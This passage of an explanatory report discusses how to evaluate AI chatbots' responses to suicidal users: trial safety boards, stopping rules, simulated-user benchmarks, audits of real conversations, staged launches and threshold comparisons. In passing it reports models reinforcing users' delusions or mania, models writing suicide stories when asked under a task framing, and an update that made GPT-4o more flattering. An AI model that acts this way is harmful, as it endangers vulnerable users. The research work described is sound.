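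A safety measure also should not deter people from joining the trial. Van Spijker's team required people to phone or message a crisis service for an identification code before they could take part. Of the 995 who had consented, only 446 got one. The trial ended up with 418 participants instead of the planned 570. It may have missed the people most reluctant to contact a crisis service, even though an online course could have reached them.

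People in danger must get the same help in both arms, but that help may still affect the arms unequally. In van Spijker's trial, the crisis service phoned 59 of the 207 participants on the course for suicidal thoughts and 37 of the 211 controls. The course group had more intense suicidal thoughts from the start, which may explain some of the difference. If the calls helped, they could have hidden a harmful effect of the course. Researchers have to accept this risk. Simon, Shortreed and colleagues (2019) argue in *Principles and procedures for data and safety monitoring in pragmatic clinical trials* that staff who discover an urgent need must put the person before the protocol, even if that blurs the comparison. The monitoring board should see how often staff step in for each arm.

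### Who can stop the trial, and on what evidence

The deployer's staff shouldn't decide whether to stop the trial, because they want the feature to succeed and can watch the results every day on an ordinary A/B testing system. Frequent checking also makes false positives more likely. If staff tested the results five times during the trial and stopped at the first one that passed the 5% significance threshold, an invitation with no effect would have about a 14% chance of appearing to help or harm. Only a statistician and an independent board should see results by arm before the trial ends.

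Experts disagree about when a study needs a board. On Nock's panel, 32% thought studies that only monitor people at risk didn't need independent safety oversight, 47% wanted it when researchers recruit people because they are at high risk, and 21% always wanted it. The case for a board is stronger when a trial changes what people in crisis are offered. *Ethical and regulatory issues of pragmatic cluster randomized trials* recommends a monitoring committee or something similar when a trial could affect illness and death. The board needs a clinician who has treated suicidal people, a statistician, someone who has been suicidal, and someone who understands the company's data well enough to recognise a logging error. It should be able to halt enrolment without the company's agreement, and the deployer should not be able to replace its members during the trial.

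The trial should stop on weaker evidence of harm than of benefit. Suppose the board looks when half the answers are in, about 1,800 per arm. Chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 1.6 percentage points between the arms in the share of users who report suicidal thoughts. The board could pause enrolment if that share were 3.2 points higher in the offer arm, but stop early for benefit only if it were 5.4 points lower. If the invitation raised the share by as much as the deployer hopes to lower it, the board would have about an even chance of catching the harm at this look. A benefit of the same size would end the trial early only about one time in ten. A harmless invitation would trigger a pause 2.5% of the time, but a pause would do little harm because everyone would still get the current response.

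Simon's team went further and planned no early stopping for benefit. Stopping would have returned every patient to usual care, and early proof of a benefit wouldn't have guaranteed that the health systems would adopt the programme. A deployer could give everyone the invitation the next day, so it has a better reason to stop early for benefit. It still needs a high threshold for stopping, because a week of better answers does not show that the invitation is safe over several months.

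Simon's trial also shows that a board can do little when outcomes are slow. The protocol called for checks for harm three times a year, starting a year after enrolment began, but records of a suicide attempt could take three months or more to arrive. The team enrolled nearly all the patients it wanted, and the harm became clear only in the final results. A deployer has faster measures, but it can also enrol people faster than any board can react. If it enrolled everyone on the first day, the board could not prevent any of the invitations. At 2,000 users a week, enrolment would take about nine weeks, and if the board found harm at its first check in the sixth week, about 3,400 people would not be invited.

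The board will also hear of attempts and deaths. At the assumed rates, 17,600 people would make about 175 suicide attempts in six months, and three or four would die, even if the invitation had no effect. A rule to stop at the first death would therefore end almost any trial of this size. Instead, the board should compare the arms and read what the assistant wrote before each death it learns of. The comparison should leave out attempts that come to light only because people in one arm have more contact with the assistant. Simon and colleagues excluded such reports from their comparison because including them would have badly biased it.

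The trial could still miss a serious harm. If the invitation raised attempts from 1.0% to 1.3%, a relative increase similar to the skills programme's, the deployer would need outcomes for almost 20,000 people per arm to have an 80% chance of detecting it. With 3,600 answers per arm, the chance is about 20%. A good result should therefore lead to a larger trial with a longer follow-up before anyone calls the invitation safe. A big deployer could certainly recruit enough people for one.

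### When the model changes halfway

Deployers replace their models often, so a trial that lasts several months will probably include an update. The deployer can't keep users in crisis on an old model if it believes the new one is safer, but it can switch both arms to the new model on the same day. The comparison stays fair because the arms still differ only in the invitation. The deployer can also report the results from before and after the update separately.

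Before the deployer switches models, testers should check that the new model still gives the crisis line first and shows the invitation only to the right users. If the update substantially changes the crisis response, the deployer should end the trial at the switch and start another, because continuing would average the invitation's effects across two different replies.

A new classifier causes a different problem because it changes who enters the trial. Hospitals adopted new diagnosis codes during Simon's trial, so the team watched for sudden rises or falls in recorded self-harm across the health systems. A deployer should likewise watch for sudden changes in how many users are flagged. If the share of flagged users who are in crisis fell from 65% to 50%, the trial would need four times as many answers as a trial with no false flags, instead of 2.4 times. The simplest solution is to keep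 using the old classifier to decide who enters the trial and let the new one trigger help for everybody.

The statistician should also check weekly for the kind of mismatch in arm sizes that cast doubt on the Australian advertising trial. With 17,600 users, a gap of more than 400 would be a clear warning.

### Before the first user and after the last

The deployer should register the trial publicly before assigning users to an arm. The registration should list the main outcome, the number of users, the groups it will examine separately, the rules for stopping, and the results that would lead it to launch or drop the invitation. Torok's team registered its trial in advance and published the full protocol. Until the trial ends, the deployer can keep private any details that would help users guess their arm.

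The deployer also has to commit to publishing whatever it finds. Van Spijker and colleagues published a trial that found no difference and acknowledged that it was too small, and other researchers can now learn from its recruitment and dropout figures. A company has more reason to stay silent, especially if its invitation did harm, so a promise is not enough. It could sign a contract that gives a university partner the counts for each arm and the right to publish them within, say, six months of the last follow-up. Simon's team planned to release a de-identified dataset with its main results, but a deployer should release less, because what people write in a crisis can identify them even without a name. A table of outcomes by arm would let others check the main result without exposing anyone.

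If the invitation helps, the control arm should get it too, as van Spijker's control group got the course on suicidal thoughts after a year. If it does harm, the deployer has to withdraw it and tell the people who received it, without suggesting that they throw away any plan they made.

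## What can be learned without randomizing users in crisis?

A deployer can learn most of what it needs to know about its assistant's replies without a trial on suicidal users, but much less about what those users do afterwards. It can use simulated conversations to find bad replies before anyone in danger reads them. Records of ordinary use can sometimes show whether a crisis response changed what people did, if the way the deployer launched it or decided who saw it allows a fair comparison. Which of two decent replies is better is hardest to establish, because the difference is probably small and could have many other causes.

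### Software in place of the user

A deployer can test a chatbot without involving people in crisis by having a language model play them. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluation built on 100 profiles of imaginary users, a tenth of whom aren't suicidal, so that the test also catches false alarms. One model plays the user and talks to the chatbot under test. Another model grades the conversation by answering up to 35 questions, such as whether the chatbot noticed the risk, asked about it and guided the user to human help. Early simulated users wrote tidy paragraphs and thanked the chatbot profusely. The team told the model to write more like its profile and to leave once the conversation stopped being useful, and many simulated users then quit in apparent frustration.

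Bentley, Belli and colleagues, in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, checked an earlier version against human judgment. Six clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations, with three clinicians rating each one without knowing which chatbot had produced it. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect, the clinicians agreed with one another at 0.77, and the grading model agreed with their consensus at 0.81. Software can therefore apply these rules about as consistently as people can. But all six clinicians worked for Spring Health, the company behind the evaluation, and had trained on its rules, so outsiders might agree less. They also gave the simulated users mixed ratings for realism, which matters more for predicting what a real person would do.

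VERA-MH grades only the text of the replies, one conversation at a time, so it can't assess Claude's banner, ChatGPT's alerts to a trusted contact, or an assistant's memory of earlier conversations.

The nonprofit Transluce published a much larger evaluation in August 2026. It generated more than 50,000 conversations between 157 simulated users and 77 variants of models released since May 2024, then graded the conversations for 14 behaviours it had defined with more than 30 clinical experts. According to Axios' *Study*, OpenAI and Anthropic scanned real chats and sent Transluce anonymized patterns, but not the chats themselves, to make the simulated users more lifelike.

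Recent models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide. They reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of the conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Transluce could access those older models only through the developer interface, so they may have behaved differently in the apps most people used. Many of the remaining failures occurred when the user presented the subject as a task, such as writing a short story about suicide. A model might urge the user to seek support but still write the story itself, so a grader that checked only for a mention of a crisis line would have passed the reply.

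Transluce argues that simulation lets researchers compare different replies in the same conversation, which they can't do in real use because no two real users have the same conversation. This makes simulation very good at finding differences between replies. But researchers can also compare replies in a randomized trial by averaging over many users, and the trial shows how real people responded.

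The third evaluation, *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), came from the data company Scale AI. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations and specified what a good reply to each should contain. The best of 25 models met 88.4% of these criteria, weighted by importance, and the median model met 71.4%. In 35.3% of the conversations where a model had fully recognised the crisis, it missed at least one criterion for directing the user to help.

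That figure makes the responses seem worse than they were. The team examined 200 of those conversations and found that 94.5% included some route to human help. Most of the failures were incomplete or generic advice. The test also found that one model's service returned no reply in 34.2% of conversations with an increasingly agitated user, but in only 0.8% of those about planning a suicide.

Longer replies tended to score higher because they had more room to meet the criteria. The top model fell to seventh place after a statistical adjustment for length. Its replies had a median length of 747 words, more than twice the median for the models overall, and a person in despair may not read that much.

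The researchers also showed each model one of its own failed replies beside one that met the criterion. For criteria that made up 85% of the missed weight, the model could identify which reply met the criterion but still rated its own failed reply as better. Either the clinicians or the models are wrong about what helps, and more simulation can't determine which.

The user in DistressBench sends the same next message whatever the assistant says. Users in the other two evaluations react, but each reaction is a language model's prediction of what such a person would write. If a deployer asked a simulated user whether it would call a crisis line, the answer would reflect the same written knowledge that human experts rely on. Experts have often guessed wrong, as they did about Simon's skills programme and the tailored Australian web pages.

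A simulator would deserve more trust if it could predict the results of trials that were not in its training data. There are too few such trials to test this properly. For now, simulation is best used to discard bad replies before real users see them.

### Volunteers who are not in crisis

Unlike simulated users, volunteers can report how they feel a month later. In a trial published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, Heinz and colleagues randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to a waiting list or to four weeks with Therabot, a therapy chatbot built at Dartmouth College. Depression scores fell by an average of 6.1 points with Therabot and 2.6 points on the waiting list. Part of that gap may come from just having something to do, which is why the FDA's advisers doubted that waiting lists make good control groups.

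The trial left out people with active suicidal thoughts, mania or psychosis. Staff also monitored the conversations and stepped in when a participant seemed unsafe or Therabot gave a bad answer. These were sensible precautions with a new treatment, but they mean the result applies to a supervised chatbot and to people who weren't suicidal when they started. Someone who writes to ChatGPT may already be suicidal, and there may be no staff monitoring the conversation.

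A 2025 study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab tested ChatGPT itself on a broader group. Fang and colleagues assigned 981 adults to use it for four weeks, by text or with one of two voices, and to talk about personal matters, impersonal ones or anything they liked. Those assigned personal matters ended up slightly lonelier than those who could talk about anything, but tended to depend on the chatbot less. People who used it more each day were also lonelier and more dependent, but the researchers had not assigned how long people used it, so heavier use may not have been the cause.

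Such a study reveals little about crises, because few participants will have one. By OpenAI's figure, 0.15% of users show explicit signs of suicidal planning in a given week, so a random sample of 981 users would include one or two of them each week.

Leaving people in acute crisis out of a trial can also make the wrong reply look better. In an invented example, an assistant asks several gentle questions before it gives the crisis line's number. Among mildly distressed volunteers, the questions might raise the share who talk to someone from 30% to 34%. Among people in acute crisis, they might lower it from 40% to 32%, because some leave before the number appears. If the trial included only the volunteers, the questions would look helpful. Reviewers of brief interventions have found a real one that seemed to help some patients and harm others.

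The Dutch helpline trial showed that researchers don't have to exclude everyone who is suicidal. A deployer could invite users who have recently had suicidal thoughts to try two responses while they feel steadier, and ask which they would rather receive. Their answers would help the deployer reject replies that people find cold or frightening, but wouldn't show what users would do at the worst moment of a crisis.

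### Auditing real conversations

An audit checks what an assistant did for real users without changing anything they see. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) audited Ash, a chatbot designed for mental health support. With an ethics board's approval, the team sampled 20,000 conversations from users who had opted in to research. A language model searched them for mentions of suicide or self-harm, and psychologists reviewed conversations that it had flagged but Ash's own classifier had missed.

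The psychologists found no conversation in which a user at risk of suicide did not get crisis resources. They found three missed mentions of self-harm, which is 0.015% of all conversations, or 0.38% of those the language model had flagged.

These rates are lower bounds, because nobody read the conversations that both the language model and the classifier had missed. In the second half of the sample, psychologists reviewed a conversation only if the model had flagged it in at least three of four runs. A random check of unflagged conversations would help, but it would have to be large. If clinicians read 1,000 of them and found no missed cases, the true rate of missed cases could still be as high as about 0.3%, or nearly 60 of the roughly 19,200 conversations the model had not flagged.

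The paper argues that published tests make Ash look riskier than it is in use. Ash gave direct answers 11.27% of the time on one set of 30 questions about suicide, compared with a 0.38% failure rate in real conversations. These figures measure different things, because the team ran the tests without Ash's safety classifier, whereas in real use a banner from that classifier counted as a success. A direct answer also isn't always dangerous, since some of the questions were harmless. Ash answered only about 5% of the questions that clinicians had rated as very low risk, while the GPT-5 models answered all of them. Four of the six authors work for Ash's maker, which is another reason for an outside team to repeat the audit.

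Platform records can also show how quickly help arrives. *Effectiveness of Hybrid AI and Human Suicide Detection Within Digital Peer Support* (Shukla, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) analysed 169,181 group chats from 2024 on Supportiv, where people with similar troubles talk to each other with a trained moderator present. When software detected possible suicidal thoughts, a moderator followed up in about 71 seconds and asked whether the person wanted to kill themselves at that moment. The 5,472 users who said yes, or who couldn't confirm that they were safe, were sent to a screen of crisis services.

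A deployer that uses human reviewers could measure the same delay, and Supportiv's figure shows how fast a staffed service can be. It doesn't show whether those 5,472 people contacted anyone. Shukla and colleagues also report that depression, which a language model scored from people's messages, fell by up to 29.3% during chats. They left out users with active suicidal thoughts because the referral changed the course of the chat. Everyone in the analysis had used the service, so some of the improvement might have happened without it. All the authors are current or former Supportiv employees.

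### Launching in stages

An audit can't show what would have happened under a different response. To estimate that, a deployer needs a comparison group that got a different response, and a gradual launch provides one. For example, a new banner might reach Canada in March and Australia in June. Suppose that between February and April, the share of flagged users who contact a crisis line rises from 10% to 13% in Canada and from 11% to 12% in Australia. If Canada's share would also have risen one point without the banner, the banner's estimated effect is two percentage points. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

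Comparing a country that has the banner with one that doesn't works only if both would otherwise have changed by the same amount. A publicity campaign in Canada in March would ruin the comparison, because with only two countries nobody could separate the campaign's effect from the banner's. With twenty regions, one local event matters less. If a deployer introduces the banner first where its current response is failing, it may see an improvement that would have happened anyway. Regions that already have the banner make poor comparisons for later ones because its effect may still be growing there, so it is safer to compare each region only with those still waiting for it.

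Randomizing the order in which regions get the banner would solve most of these problems, but it would turn the launch into a randomized trial, like Gould's at the crisis centres. Everyone would still get the banner eventually, and nobody would get less than before.

When a change reaches all users on the same day, the deployer can compare them only with earlier users. Two years of weekly figures are better evidence than one figure from before and one from after, because they show the existing trend, the seasons and how much the rate normally varies, so a sudden break at the launch stands out. The evidence is stronger still if the change is later reversed. OpenAI's update that made GPT-4o more flattering reached everyone by 25 April 2025, and the company began withdrawing it three days later. If the update affected how often flagged users sought help, that rate should have changed after the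 launch and returned after the withdrawal, a pattern few other causes would produce. OpenAI could check this in its own records, though a few days of data may be too little.

A new classifier can create a false break in the data. Suppose 150 of 1,000 flagged users (15%) contact a crisis line. A more sensitive classifier then flags another 500 people with milder distress, 25 of whom contact the line. The rate drops to 11.7% even though nobody's behaviour has changed. As in a trial, the remedy is to keep the old classifier running in the background.

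### Just above and just below the threshold

A classifier gives each message a score, and the deployer picks the score at which a banner appears. The deployer can then compare users just above that threshold, who see the banner, with users just below it, who don't but may differ by little more than how they worded a message. This comparison, called a regression discontinuity design, comes closer to a randomized trial than anything else a deployer can do with existing records.

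Suppose the banner appears at scores of 0.80 and above. Within a week, 17% of users who first scored between 0.80 and 0.81 contact a crisis line, compared with 12% of those who first scored between 0.79 and 0.80. With 1,000 users on each side, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 1.6 percentage points, so the five-point gap is probably not due to chance.

The banner doesn't account for all of the five-point difference in contact, because users with higher scores are more likely to be in crisis and may seek help more often anyway. If contact rises by one point with each hundredth of the score, the banner accounts for only four points. To correct for this, researchers fit a line to the users on each side of 0.80 and measure the jump between the lines at that score.

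Some users just below the threshold will cross it later in the conversation. If a fifth of all users just below it end up seeing the banner, and everyone above it saw the banner at once, the share who see it differs by 80 percentage points between the groups. Dividing the four-point difference in outcomes by 0.8 gives an effect of about five points for seeing the banner.

This estimate applies to people who score near 0.80. It is weak evidence about someone who scores 0.99, who may be in much greater danger and may already have decided whether to call. It also compares the banner with no banner, so it doesn't help in choosing between wordings. It is most useful for deciding where to set the threshold. If the banner helps people at 0.80, the deployer has a good reason to lower the threshold to 0.75 and could then compare people just above and below that score.

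Measuring contact by taps on the banner would spoil the study, because people who never saw the banner can't tap it. The deployer needs an outcome that it records the same way for people who saw the banner and people who didn't, such as answers to a follow-up question.

The comparison also fails if something else changes at 0.80. If the same score moves the conversation to a safer model, the four points measure the combined effect of the model and the banner. Users may also learn which words bring up the banner and avoid them. More people who fear the police would then score just below the threshold and lower the contact rate there, making the banner look better than it is. An unusually large number of users just under 0.80 would suggest this is happening.

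A timer can create a similar comparison. After a user sees Claude's banner, it doesn't reappear for about two hours. Someone who triggers the classifier again after an hour and fifty minutes won't see a second banner, but someone who does so after two hours and ten minutes will. Users are unlikely to know about the timer, so Anthropic could compare these two groups to learn whether repeating a referral helps. Experts disagree about that, and the comparison wouldn't withhold anything users now get.

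### Imitating a trial with existing records

Sometimes there is no threshold or staged launch, and researchers can only compare users who did something with users who didn't. Epidemiologists then try to imitate a trial, using a method called target trial emulation. They write down the trial they would have liked to run, including who could join, what each arm would do, when follow-up would start and what outcomes they would count. Then they look in the records for people who fit each arm. Much of the method's value comes from requiring researchers to choose a starting time.

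A made-up study of safety plans shows why this matters. Of 10,000 flagged users, 100 attempt suicide in the first two weeks. Half of the remaining 9,900 then make a safety plan, which has no effect, and 1% of each half attempt suicide in the following two weeks. An analyst who sorts everyone by whether they ever made a plan will find about 50 attempts among 4,950 planners, or 1%, and about 150 among the other 5,050, or 3%. The plan seems to prevent two-thirds of attempts because the group without one includes the first 100 people, who attempted suicide before they had a chance to make a plan. Counting everyone's attempts only from the day the plans were made removes the error.

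People who choose to make a safety plan differ from people who don't, and imitating a trial can't remove that difference. A deployer can compare users who wrote similar things beforehand, which is more than a hospital record usually allows, but it won't know which of them had already decided to get help. Comparisons without random assignment are sometimes right. The one in the veterans' hospitals found a benefit from safety plans similar to the one found in the jail trial. But the hospitals, not the patients, had decided whether to offer the plans, so that comparison was fairer than one between users who chose for themselves.

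### The launch of 988

Even with excellent data, these methods can produce different findings about the same change. After the American crisis line switched to a three-digit number in July 2022, Patel, Liu and Jena found fewer suicides among young people than expected from past trends, whereas Hansen, Kannan and Zhang found no effect on suicides. Both teams could use nationwide death records, which no deployer has for its users.

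Patel's team used a long record of past deaths to project deaths after the 988 Lifeline launched. AJMC's *988 Lifeline Launch Linked to 11% Drop in Youth Suicide Deaths* (2026) reports the results for several groups.

| Group | Change in answered calls | Suicides compared with projection |
|---|---|---|
| Ages 15 to 34, whole country | – | −11.0% |
| Ages 15 to 34, ten states where calls grew most | +146.2% | −18.2% |
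| Ages 15 to 34, ten states where calls grew least | +23.6% | −10.6% |
| Ages 65 and over, whole country | – | −4.5% |

The team found no significant change in deaths from cancer, so a fault in the death records is an unlikely explanation. England had no comparable launch and saw no similar fall, which is evidence against a cause shared by both countries. Leaving the pandemic years out of the projection made little difference.

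The comparison between states provides the best evidence for an effect, but it also suggests that the effect was smaller than 11%. If suicides had fallen in proportion to the growth in calls, and nothing else had changed, they would have fallen by about 3% in the ten states with the least growth, not 10.6%. A straight line through the two groups of states predicts a fall of about 9% even where calls didn't grow at all. Most of the national drop may therefore have another cause. However, a line through only two points is weak evidence, and knowing the phone number might reassure people who never call it.

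The difference between the states may not be due to calls either. A researcher outside the team points out in Scientific American's *Young adult suicide rates dropped after U.S. launched 988 hotline* that states where use grew more may also have invested more in prevention generally. The new number also came with a $1.5 billion campaign to expand crisis centres, according to Harvard Gazette's *Simpler is better when it comes to saving lives* (2026), so national data over time can't separate the effect of the number from that of the money.

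Hansen and colleagues used difference-in-differences, but every state got the new number on the same day, so no late states could serve as controls. They instead compared states by how many calls each had failed to answer locally before the launch, since states with large gaps had the most to gain. The number of states that answered at least 90% of calls locally rose from 8 before the launch to 26 in May 2026, according to KFF. But in the states that had gained most, the team found no clear improvement in people's mental health or in suicides. The study is good evidence about the effect of the extra capacity, but weaker evidence about the effect of the easier number.

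*Design considerations for developing measures of policy implementation in quantitative evaluations* describes a plan for a later study that may do better because it will compare states that adopted a phone bill fee to fund 988 with states that didn't. The researchers will first interview the people who run the crisis centres to learn how the funding works in practice, then look at suicides, self-reported attempts and emergency visits. But states choose whether to charge the fee, so those that do may differ in other ways.

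The government could have made this much easier by giving the new money to states in a random order over a year or two. A deployer could launch a new crisis response the same way, far more easily.

### Who outside the companies could hold the data?

Outsiders can run simulations and recruit volunteers themselves, but for nearly everything else they need the companies' records. So far, companies have decided what to share. Transluce published a template of its agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and a dataset describing how people talk to ChatGPT and Claude about mental health. That is unusually open, but OpenAI and Anthropic scanned the conversations themselves, and nobody could work out how a user fared from the patterns Transluce received.

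Saltz and Leibowicz report in their primer that participants in Partnership on AI's March 2026 workshop wanted neutral infrastructure. One idea was for a trusted third party, rather than any one company, to hold sensitive interaction data and make it available to researchers. Participants also wanted benchmarks shared across the industry and a standing advisory group of companies, clinicians, evaluators and people who had been suicidal. Partnership on AI was pursuing the advisory group. Saltz and Leibowicz don't say in the primer who the third party should be, who would pay for it or what companies would have to hand over.

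A university could hold the data. It has ethics boards and experience with confidential health data, but it may depend on AI companies for grants. A public health agency could more easily connect users with death records. In the United States, health researchers can already submit names and birth dates to the National Death Index, which matches them against registered deaths. But people who fear the police may be even less willing to confide in an assistant if a government agency holds the records. A nonprofit might seem less threatening, but Crisis Text Line, a nonprofit, licensed its conversations to a company it had created. Whoever holds the data should be under a binding ban on selling it.

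For most of the studies described here, the archive would need only the classifier's score, the response each user got, the time, the region, and any answers to follow-up questions, not transcripts. Researchers could submit their analysis and receive only totals, so they would never see anyone's record. A threshold study also needs scores from people just below the threshold, whom the deployer never flagged and whose scores it might not keep. Those people have the strongest claim to be left alone, since the deployer decided that they probably weren't in crisis. The deployer should ask users for permission in advance, as Ash's maker did, and accept that those who agree might not be typical.

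Deployers could publish the date and place of every change to their crisis response without sharing any user's data. Outsiders could then look for a change in calls to crisis lines. The US crisis line, 988, has received more than 23 million calls, texts and chats since its launch, roughly half a million a month. If a deployer flagged 300,000 Americans a week and a new response led an additional one in a hundred of them to contact 988, that would add about 13,000 contacts a month, less than 3% of the total. That increase would not be noticeable in the national figures, which also rise and fall with the news. It might be visible if half the states got the new response a few months before the others.
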